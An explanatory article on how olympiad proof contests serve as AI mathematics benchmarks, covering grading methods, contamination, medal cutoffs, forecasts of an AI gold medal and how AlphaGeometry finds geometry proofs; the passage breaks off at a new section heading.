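# Olympiad proof benchmarks for AI: why they were thought hard and how models overtook them

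## What an olympiad proof test measures

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone on six problems, and most of the marks are for the written proofs. AI researchers have used problems from the IMO and similar contests to test mathematical reasoning since about 2019, and many expected machines to fail the test for years. An AI system reached a silver-medal score in 2024, language models (programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text) reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and models scored full marks in July 2026. The meaning of these scores depends on what the contests ask for and who marks the answers.

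### The contests

Under the IMO's General Regulations, the contest runs over two consecutive days. Each morning, contestants get three problems and four and a half hours to solve them. The problems use only pre-university mathematics and must not have been used in any other competition. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO, with six problems over two days and 7 points per problem. Students qualify through earlier rounds, including the AIME, which requires only numerical answers. The Putnam, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has twelve proof problems in two three-hour sessions, with each problem marked out of 10. Contestants have an average of half an hour per problem, compared with an hour and a half at the IMO.

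Wyatt's Notes' *IMO preparation* explains that each day's IMO paper, by convention, runs from an accessible problem to a hard one, so Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) show how large the difference in difficulty can be. All six members of the UK team scored the full 7 points on Problems 1 and 4. One of them solved every problem, but the other five together scored only one point on Problem 3 and four on Problem 6.

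At ELMO 2026, a small American contest with six problems, each marked out of 7, the 37 contestants averaged 6.41 on Problem 1, 0.32 on Problem 3 and 0.14 on Problem 6. None of their 222 marks was a 4 or a 5. Graders at such contests first decide whether a script amounts to a solution. They then take about a point off a solution for minor flaws, or give an incomplete attempt a few points for real progress. A total of 28 therefore usually means four solved problems, and rarely six problems each two-thirds done.

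IMO medals are awarded by rank. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, quotes the rule: at most half the contestants get a medal, unless two thirds of the Jury (the contest's decision-making body) vote for more, and gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. In 2026, half the contestants was 333 students. Because many students had tied scores, the closest the Jury could get was 313 or 349 medals, and it chose 349.

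The score needed for a medal therefore changes every year. The IMO's *Results* lists the cutoffs up to 2025, and the British Mathematical Olympiad gives those for 2026.

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 23 |
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A score of 30 was enough for gold in 2021, 2024 and 2026, but only for silver in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The score an AI system needs to reach "gold-medal level" therefore varies by year, and the list of problems it solved is more informative than the medal.

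### Proofs and final answers

Most mathematical tests for AI are final-answer benchmarks, in which a program compares the model's number or expression with the known answer and ignores the reasoning behind it. This takes little effort and leaves no room for dispute over the marks. In a proof benchmark, the marker reads the whole argument, and a correct answer with a flawed argument loses most of the marks. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof or Bluff?* that models which rivalled top human contestants on final answers mostly scored below 5% on the proofs of that year's USAMO.

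Problem 3 of IMO 2026 is a good example because it requires both an answer and a proof. Two players share a stick of length 1. Liu Bang marks up to n points on it, Xiang Yu marks up to n more, they cut at every mark, and then they take turns claiming pieces, with Liu going first. The greatest total length Liu can guarantee himself is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which is 2/3 for one mark each, 4/7 for two and 8/15 for three. Anyone who works out the first few cases can guess the general formula, and that guess would earn full marks on a final-answer benchmark.

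A proof has to show that Liu can always get the amount given by the formula and that Xiang can always stop him from getting more. Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, describes a common and plausible attempt at the second part, in which Xiang repeatedly looks at the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts from it a piece equal to the second longest. Chen gives a stick in five segments, of lengths 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09, on which every strategy of this form leaves Liu with more than the formula allows. A contestant who relies on this argument has therefore not proved the formula, even though the formula is correct.

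### IMO 2026 Problem 1 in full

Problem 1 of the same contest needs nothing beyond school arithmetic. A blackboard holds 2026 integers greater than 1, "not necessarily different". In a move, "Confucius chooses two integers m > 1 and n > 1" standing in different places and replaces them with

gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm the least common multiple. He goes on "while it is possible to do so". The problem then has two parts:

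- (a) Show that, "regardless of the choices of Confucius", finitely many moves lead to a board with just one number M above 1.
- (b) Show that M comes out the same whichever moves he makes.

On a board with only the numbers 12 and 18, the gcd is 6 and the lcm is 36, so the first move replaces them with 6 and 36/6 = 6. A second move gives 6 and 6/6 = 1. Only one number above 1 remains, so M would be 6.

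For 12 and 18, M equals the gcd, 6, but this doesn't hold for every pair of starting numbers. From 4 and 8 the moves run (4, 8) → (4, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 1), so M is 2, while the gcd is 4.

Factoring the numbers into primes reveals the true rule. Suppose a prime p occurs a times in one of the chosen numbers and b times in the other, where a ≤ b. Then p occurs a times in the gcd and b times in the lcm, so it occurs b − a times in the lcm divided by the gcd. A move therefore turns the exponents (a, b) into (a, b − a).

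Any whole number that divides both a and b also divides b − a. Conversely, any number that divides both a and b − a divides their sum, b. So the old and new pairs have the same common divisors, and therefore the same gcd. (The gcd of a number and 0 is the number itself.) The move leaves the other 2024 numbers alone, so the gcd of p's exponents across the whole board never changes. Chen remarks that this is essentially Euclid's algorithm on 2026 numbers.

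On the final board, p has exponent 0 in each of the 2025 ones, so the gcd of all its exponents is its exponent in M. The starting numbers therefore determine M, which proves part (b). For 12 = 2²·3 and 18 = 2·3², the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and those of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have gcd 1, so M = 2·3 = 6. For 4 = 2² and 8 = 2³, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 3, which also have gcd 1, so M = 2.

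With only two numbers, Confucius has no real choice of route, so this example includes a 3 along with the 4 and the 8. If he works on 4 and 8 first, he reaches 2, 1 and 3, and then 2 and 3 become 1 and 6. If he starts with 4 and 3, he gets 1 and 12, and then 12 and 8 become (4, 6), (2, 6), (2, 3) and finally (1, 6). Both orders leave 1, 1 and 6, so M is 6 either way.

Part (a) needs a reason why the moves run out. There are two cases.

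- If m and n have no common factor, they become 1 and mn. The product of all the numbers on the board stays the same, but the board gains a 1, and no later move can touch a 1. This can happen at most 2026 times.
- If their gcd is some g > 1, the new pair has product lcm(m, n) = mn/g, so the product of the board falls. That product is a positive whole number and no move ever raises it, so it can fall only finitely many times.

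Hence the process stops, and it stops only when fewer than two numbers exceed 1. It remains to rule out a board of all 1s. Every move leaves at least one number above 1 (mn in the first case, g in the second), so that board can never arise.

A grader would look for the stopping argument in both cases, the step that rules out a board of 1s, a proof that the gcd of the exponents never changes, and the link from that gcd to M. The step about the board of 1s is easy to forget. Chen, who writes tersely for experienced readers, omits it and goes straight from the stopping argument to the result. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints in full a proof by K2-Horizon-7B, a small language model, that includes a paragraph on this step. Whether a contestant would lose a mark for such an omission depends on the grading scheme.

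Suppose a contestant hands in only the correct formula for M, which is to raise each prime to the gcd of its exponents and multiply the results. This would get full marks on a final-answer benchmark where the task was to compute M for a given board. But contestants are asked for a proof in both parts of the problem and for M in neither, so the formula alone would probably earn one point for indicating the right invariant, or nothing.

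Grading schemes differ in generosity, so two IMO totals out of 42 can rest on quite different rules. A 2026 marking scheme for the IMC, a contest for university students that marks each problem out of 10, gives 4 points for guessing the correct function and 1 point for checking it. By contrast, the grading standard in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which covers AI proofs of the IMO 2026 problems, awards 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacks a proof.

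### Who does the marking

Human experts traditionally mark proofs using a grading scheme, which lists the steps that earn partial or full marks. Petrov and colleagues recruited four experts, each a former member of a national IMO team or a finalist in a national selection. The USAMO publishes no solutions or grading schemes, so the team wrote its own, drawing on solutions from an online forum that it had checked, and held a trial run on three problems from the year before. Two judges then marked each proof independently. Eleven models made four attempts at each of six problems, producing 264 proofs that required 528 readings. Experts can follow an unexpected approach and give sensible partial credit, but they are scarce and marking takes them a long time.

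Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Checking is automatic, so it takes little work and needs no human reader. Most of the work is in translating the problem into Lean and writing the proof in it, which a person or model must do first. Lean also gives no partial credit, and Petrov and colleagues object that a small slip can make Lean reject an otherwise valid proof.

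Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but Leang and colleagues stress that it cannot determine whether that statement matches the original problem. For example, a careless translator might write Problem 1 as the claim that some sequence of moves ends with one number above 1, when the task is to prove this for every sequence. Lean would accept a proof of the weaker claim. Leang and colleagues use a language model to catch such mismatches, and for that reason call the result a "soft" certificate.

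The third option is a machine grader, a language model that assigns the marks. The instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) give the grader the problem, a reference solution, the specific marking guidelines and the proof to assess. It must check the proof step by step and watch for solutions that "pretend" to be correct. Machine grading needs no translation or panel of medallists, but careful grading takes a fair amount of computing time. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that collected 48 machine judgments on each finalist proof before choosing which to submit to IMO 2026. The larger drawback is that machine marks are harder to trust. Model-based marking gave that entry roughly 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30.

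### Why researchers wait for a new contest

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or their solutions, in a model's training data. A score on a contaminated test may reflect memory more than reasoning, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it does. Old olympiad problems are widely available online with several solutions each, so any test built from them may be contaminated.

Testing models on a contest held within the past week largely avoids the problem of solutions appearing in their training data. Petrov and colleagues ran most of their models within hours of the 2025 USAMO's release, and the models in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* had all finished training before the IMO 2026 problems came out. The IMO also insists on new problems, which are less likely to have worked solutions online.

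This protection doesn't last long. Contestants sat the IMO 2026 papers on 15 and 16 July, and Chen's solutions are dated 17 July, so training text collected after that may include them. Moshkov and colleagues instead commissioned 200 problems for their benchmark, working with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, but they then released the problems, so later training text may include those too. Another option is to keep the problems secret, as the makers of the FrontierMath benchmark do, but Petrov and colleagues complain that this makes it hard for outsiders to follow progress.

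Fresh contests also have few problems. With six problems, Petrov and colleagues could separate their four best models from most of the others, but could not reliably rank the models within either group.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that the top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues already described GSM8K and MATH, two older final-answer benchmarks, as effectively solved, and the AIME as close to it. By September 2026 a system from Leang and colleagues scored 100% on AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 round of HMMT, another American contest, whichever of four models supplied the reasoning. Setting new problems every year does not prevent saturation, because the organisers write them for strong teenagers, whose abilities do not rise as fast as the models' do.

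## 2019 to 2022: the gold medal becomes a challenge, and forecasters give it low odds

### The IMO Grand Challenge

An IMO gold medal became a public target for AI in September 2019, when Leonardo de Moura pointed members of the Lean community's forum to a new website for the *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019), a challenge to build an AI that could win one. De Moura had created Lean at Microsoft Research, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, was one of the challenge's founders. When a forum member asked whether there was a reward, de Moura offered glory, "AI legend status" and a seven-digit salary.

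Selsam told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that IMO problems were the hardest kind that smart people can learn to solve fairly reliably. The magazine suggested the 2020 contest might be the last without an AI competitor, but that prediction was several years too early.

The IMO Grand Challenge website proposed a "formal-to-formal" test, in which the AI receives each problem as a Lean statement and must return a Lean proof. This avoids disputes over marking, and it spares the AI the work of translating the problem. The other proposed rules were:

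- The AI gets the same time as a human contestant, with no limit on computing power.
- Lean must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a solution. There is no partial credit.
- The AI cannot use the internet.
- Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest, and others must be able to reproduce it easily.

Without partial credit, an AI's total is always a multiple of 7. Every gold cutoff since 2022 has been above 28, so an AI would have needed five complete proofs each year.

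The founders called these rules preliminary, and two of them caused trouble. Many IMO problems ask contestants to find something, such as the greatest length that Liu Bang can guarantee in the stick problem of 2026. If the Lean statement includes the formula, the AI is given part of the answer. If it leaves a blank, a program could fill it with "the greatest length that Liu can guarantee", which is true but doesn't solve the problem. Forum members were still collecting examples of such answers in 2020 to work out what should count. In a later discussion of the rules, one participant called the openness rule ideal but perhaps not feasible, because the winner might be a single billion-dollar model that its owner would not give away.

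That is close to what happened. Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread on the same forum, Thaman (2025) praised the DeepMind result but said it failed two of the four criteria, because the model had not used Lean and outsiders could not reproduce the result. Another participant suggested relaxing both conditions, since the IMO itself had confirmed the marks. Thaman objected to waiving agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, added that the challenge was always meant to require theorem provers and open-source methods.

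Other systems met only some of the conditions. Google DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 wrote Lean proofs. People had translated the problems by hand, which the formal-to-formal rule allows, but the system needed up to three days for some problems, according to the announcement quoted in *AI achieves silver medal standard solving international*. Harmonic's Aristotle wrote Lean proofs for the 2025 problems but was not open source. NVIDIA's 2026 entry has a published recipe, but it wrote proofs for human readers rather than in Lean. One participant in Thaman's thread called the challenge "sort of dead", and no system is known to have met all the conditions.

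### The AIMO Prize

In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets announced the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) in *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. The fund offers a grand prize of $5 million and up to $5 million more for progress toward it. The AIMO Prize is separate from both the IMO and the Grand Challenge.

AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* sets three conditions for the grand prize. The AI must read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that an expert panel can grade by the usual olympiad criteria. It must perform at gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition. Its makers must have followed AIMO's public sharing protocol. For the first progress prize, in 2024, AIMO required teams to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

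On the day of the launch, Renshaw (2023) noted in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* that this made the prize "informal-to-informal", the reverse of the Grand Challenge. He still thought formal proof would be the best way to win it. The gold-medal models of 2025 did not use Lean, so the AIMO organisers' framing proved more accurate on that point.

Publicly available models now seem able to reach the required standard. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with public weights, scored 30 on the IMO 2026 problems, one point above the gold cutoff. The score is unofficial because Cline, which makes software for running such models, organised the test itself. More importantly, the test was not an AIMO-approved competition.

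The grand prize is not known to have been awarded. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) organisers were launching another contest, with six IMO-style problems graded by experts. It was open only to models built on three fully open model families. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), a Japanese research institute's notice for an event in July, says that the year's competition drew over 4,000 teams and awarded over $2.5 million. The notice does not mention the $5 million grand prize, as it surely would have if that prize had been among the awards.

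### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known forecasts of an IMO gold came out of an argument about how abruptly advanced AI would arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed at the 2008 IMO, expected fairly smooth progress, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, expected jumps. They wanted a question that would resolve within a few years and to which they would assign different odds. They settled on the IMO in November 2021 and restated their numbers in early 2022, after OpenAI reported progress on formal olympiad problems.

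Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at any of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky was forecasting whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, so a model that a company kept private would still count. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on one of those exams.

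Christiano was doubtful mainly because the hardest IMO problems, especially the ad hoc ones that fit no standard method, looked very hard for machines. He had raised his estimate for gold substantially after looking through past papers and medal cutoffs. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, Problems 2 and 5 sometimes yield to brute force, and in some years solving four problems is enough for gold. With four contests to try, an AI might well get an easy paper in one of them. He thought a bronze or silver was much more likely than gold and put the chance of one at perhaps 20%, though he hadn't considered that figure carefully.

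Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* found that four full solutions had been enough for gold in 3 of the previous 10 years. Four were not enough at any contest from 2022 to 2025, so the lucky year Christiano had in mind never came. Models won gold in 2025, when the cutoff was the highest of those four years, which makes it harder to attribute Christiano's wrong forecast to an easy medal.

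Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and gave few reasons specific to the IMO. In the comments, one reader guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him. Christiano was also uneasy that Yudkowsky's position was not the more contrarian one, since a win for Yudkowsky would then be weaker evidence for his particular view of AI.

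### Problems that are easy for machines

Several commenters thought Christiano was underrating old-fashioned methods. Some IMO problems are hard for teenagers because they require long calculations, which computers can do easily.

Many geometry problems are like this. A program can give every point coordinates, so that "these lines are perpendicular" or "these four points lie on a circle" becomes a polynomial equation. Proving the theorem then means showing that one equation follows from the others, which algebra software can often check. One commenter thought such a program could probably already solve most IMO geometry problems, with translating the text as the main difficulty.

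Inequalities in three variables are another example. A program can sometimes prove that an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For instance,

a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca = ½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²],

and the right-hand side is clearly at least 0. Finding the squares takes a person some ingenuity, but a program can search for them systematically. A commenter pointed out that Problem 3 of IMO 2005 falls to this method in one line, if somebody has written the tool.

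Christiano accepted much of this. He put the chance of a three-variable inequality appearing as the hardest problem at 2–3% a year, and thought it could easily reach 10% over four contests. He gave a machine a 50% chance of solving one if somebody made a serious effort. Multiplying the 10% by the 50% gives a 5% chance of a win on such an inequality, which is more than the 4% he had given a machine for solving the hardest problem, whatever its type. He kept the 4% and said he would regard a win on such an inequality as a technicality.

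The most detailed objection came from a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO. He counted 14 points from two geometry problems and gave better than even odds that, by 2024, AI could solve the easier combinatorics problems (about counting and arranging things). That left one medium problem in algebra or number theory. He thought a collection of specialised solvers might score 35 on a paper like 2015's without coming close to solving Problem 6. He concluded that AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, by a wider margin than Christiano's two to one.

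He was right about the points, since the language models that won gold in 2025 scored exactly 35 and failed Problem 6, which was combinatorics. But they worked in ordinary English and did not rely on a geometry solver for 14 points.

### The 2022 tournament

A much larger group considered the question a few months later in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They included domain experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

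According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given the gold-medal result of July 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. The experts' estimate was almost the same as Christiano's, while the superforecasters' was far lower.

Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests: MATH, which is graded on final answers; MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

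| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that actual scores on MATH and MMLU after one year were at the far optimistic end of an earlier set of forecasts. The evaluation of those forecasts appeared in mid-2022, around when the tournament began, but superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH result less than a 10% chance.

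### The betting markets

Early in 2022, a reader of the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky opened a market on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, users bet on whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Another reader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40% in the market's early days, which was still far above both forecasters' estimates. But the price was not very reliable, because a few early bets could move it a long way and correcting it meant tying up play money for almost four years.

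Commenters on the market noted two price jumps in July 2024, one of 20 points around a leaked report that DeepMind had reached silver level and another of 30 points when the company confirmed it. Neither gain lasted, and on 12 July 2025, days before the last IMO that could count, the price was 45%, about where it had stood in early 2022. A week later, after OpenAI's announcement, it was 93%.

### Scoring the forecasts

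Log scoring is a standard way to compare such forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits. The penalty is zero for a forecast of 100%, 1 bit for 50%, and another bit each time p halves again.

The 2025 models were closed, but *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. That fits the terms of Yudkowsky's forecast, so the result counts as the gold medal he was forecasting.

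| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Made in | Probability | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | mid-2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | early 2022 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Domain experts | mid-2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | early 2022 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Manifold, after the early selling | early 2022 | 40% | 1.3 |
| Manifold, before the contest | July 2025 | 45% | 1.2 |

The questions did not all have the same wording, and the last forecaster had three more years of evidence, so small differences mean little.

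Yudkowsky beat Christiano by log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have won by log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. The margins are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so a year without one would have surprised neither of them.

The bet was still fair to both men, since each could expect to gain by his own estimate. At Yudkowsky's 16%, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At Christiano's 8%, his expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits.

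Christiano had suggested in advance how observers should adjust their trust in the two forecasters after the result. Someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's after a gold, or give Christiano's 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's if none came. One commenter replied that these factors were far too large, because neither man had put much work into the question, and proposed 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed. The doubling would be correct if each man's forecast reflected everything he knew, but neither claimed that it did.

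### The hardest problem

Christiano's 4% forecast used a rule to choose the hardest problem. This was normally Problem 6, but it was Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra.

The exception applied in 2024 because Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, so Problem 3 was the one that counted. DeepMind's silver-medal system solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 but not 3 or 5, so it did not meet the condition. If Christiano had written only "Problem 6", the answer would have depended on the time limit, because the system took up to three days on some problems.

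Under the rule, the 2025 problem is Problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering a large grid with rectangular tiles. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's solved it. Later models don't count, because the AI had to exist before the contest.

The narrower forecast held, so Christiano lost only 0.06 bits on his 4%. He was rather lucky that it held in 2024, since a system did solve the problem in the slot where the IMO usually puts its hardest. But the results fit his underlying claim that ad hoc problems were the obstacle for machines. In both years the systems failed on combinatorics, where such problems are common. He was wrong, though, about how much an AI could win without solving them.

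He had also said that a gold without solving the hardest problem would move him towards expecting powerful AI sooner, though by less than a gold that included solving it.

### How much one result can show

Events with a probability of 16% happen about one time in six, and those with a probability of 8% about one time in twelve. A single gold medal therefore can't show that Yudkowsky was well calibrated, or even that 8% was a bad estimate. The superforecasters' 2.3%, about one in 43, is harder to defend. Someone who had said 50% would have given the actual result about 22 times as high a probability.

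The other AI questions in the tournament show the same pattern. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four results gives a figure about 65 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. This ratio overstates the experts' advantage because the four results are not independent. Rapid improvement in language models drove all of them, so a forecaster who failed to anticipate it would get all four wrong for the same reason.

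The lead disappears over the full set of short-run questions, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy. Both groups expected too much progress in areas such as climate technology, so cautious forecasts did better there. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The IMO result alone makes superforecasters look much less accurate than they were overall, though it gives a reasonable picture of their AI forecasts.

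The result is even harder to apply to the dispute that produced the bet. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Yudkowsky's 1 bit counts in his favour on the speed of AI progress in mathematics, but it is very weak evidence about how abruptly AI will transform the world.

### Forecasts since 2025

Short-term forecasts have been better. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was 21 November 2025, and the middle half of the predictions ran from June 2025 to August 2026, though only 15 people had contributed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. The respondents were largely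 young AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, so the better forecasts came partly from different people rather than from earlier forecasters correcting themselves.

Forecasts for the AIMO grand prize were instead too optimistic. On 22 July 2025, just after the gold-medal announcements, Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* put the chance of an award before 2026 at 52%. By 30 October, Manifold's *When will an AI win the $5 million XTX AI Mathematical Olympiad* put it at 10%. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) was more cautious in July 2025, with 17% for that year and 32% for 2026. The early Manifold traders seem to have treated gold-medal capability as nearly the same thing as winning the prize, which also required a public model and an approved competition.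 A private laboratory's gold guaranteed neither.

Prices from 2026 have the same problem. A market listed in Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* stood at 78% in April. Models had already achieved this in 2025, but the market resolves through the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, not company announcements, so traders were pricing the award rules as much as the mathematics. Only about $2,600 was on offer, so small bets could shift the price.

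None of this tests whether people have become better at forecasting AI several years ahead, which is where the 2022 forecasts went wrong. Multi-year forecasts made since July 2025 have had little time to resolve. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, much the same split as on the gold medal.

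## 2024: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof reach a silver-medal score

In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a program that solved almost as many olympiad geometry problems as an average gold medallist. Six months later, AlphaGeometry 2 and another system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 points on the IMO 2024 problems, one point short of gold. Both systems pair a neural network, which suggests steps, with a program that follows strict logical rules.

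### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system in which a symbolic engine and a language model take turns. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and deduces everything it can. If it doesn't reach the required conclusion, the language model adds one new point to the diagram and the engine runs again.

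The engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" wherever they fit. The other does arithmetic with angles, lengths and ratios by turning each known equality into a linear equation. For example, "the angle between AB and BC equals the angle between XY and YZ" becomes

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ),

where s is the direction of a line, measured from the horizontal. Ratios of lengths fit the same form after taking logarithms. Linear algebra then finds the consequences. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for instance, a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d. The two parts exchange new facts until neither finds any more, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

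The engine can only derive facts about points already in the diagram, but many olympiad proofs depend on an extra one, called an auxiliary point. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the task of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The engine starts with AB = AC and finds no proof.
2. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC as well as AB = AC, and AD is a side of both triangle ABD and triangle ACD. The two triangles have the same three side lengths, so they are congruent.
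4. Angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C.

A diagram has infinitely many possible auxiliary points, and on hard problems AlphaGeometry's first suggestion rarely works. It therefore keeps up to 512 promising sequences of added points, tries 32 ways of extending each, and stops after 16 rounds if it has found no proof. Its proof of Problem 3 from IMO 2015 has 109 logical steps and needs three auxiliary points.

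### A hundred million invented theorems

People have written very few geometry proofs in a form that machines can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own to train a language model. Their program drew nearly a billion random diagrams and ran the symbolic engine on each to find every fact it could deduce. For each fact, the program then traced the deductions backwards to find which parts of the diagram the proof needed.

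Some proofs use points that the statement doesn't mention, and the model has to learn to add these auxiliary points. Suppose a random diagram contained the isosceles triangle above, with the midpoint D already drawn. The engine would prove that the angles at B and C are equal, and the trace would show that the proof used D. The program would then remove D from the problem and make "construct D" the first step of the solution.

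Generating the theorems and proofs took 72 hours on 100,000 processors. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed at least one auxiliary point. The longest proof had 247 steps. The team trained a small model of 151 million parameters on the full set, then trained it further on the 9 million. The system solved 25 of its 30 test problems with both training stages, 23 without the second and 21 without the first.

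Synthetic data also reduces the risk of contamination, since the model isn't trained on human solutions. The team searched the generated theorems for the test problems and found none. They did find nearly 20 problems from an easier collection of 231, so the theorems generated from random diagrams included some textbook geometry.

### The 30-problem test

The test set, IMO-AG-30, contains IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022 that AlphaGeometry's input language can express, which excludes, for example, inequalities and combinatorial geometry. The results in the table come from Trinh and colleagues, and the medallists' averages come from *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025).

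| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in English | 0 |
| Gröbner bases | 4 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

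Gröbner bases and Wu's method are versions of the coordinate approach that commenters on Christiano's forecast had in mind. In theory they can solve every problem in the set, but their polynomial equations often become too large to handle, and Trinh and colleagues counted only problems solved within 48 hours. The methods also don't produce proofs a person could follow, whereas AlphaGeometry's proofs use angles and similar triangles, as a student's would.

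The comparison with medallists is approximate. Trinh and colleagues converted contestants' marks into fractions of a problem, so 4 points out of 7 counted as 0.57, while programs scored either 0 or 1 on each problem. The contestants read the problems in ordinary language and had other problems to solve in the same session. AlphaGeometry received the problems translated into a formal language, and it could attempt only geometry, which meant at most two problems in a typical paper. It solved both in 2000 and in 2015, and a coach of the American team recommended full marks for those solutions, which would give it 14 points each year, enough for a bronze medal.

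Geometry may also suit machines unusually well. Ngô Bảo Châu, a Fields medallist quoted by Google DeepMind, compared solving these problems to playing chess because each step offers rather few sensible moves, though he still found it stunning that the method worked.

### How much did the language model add?

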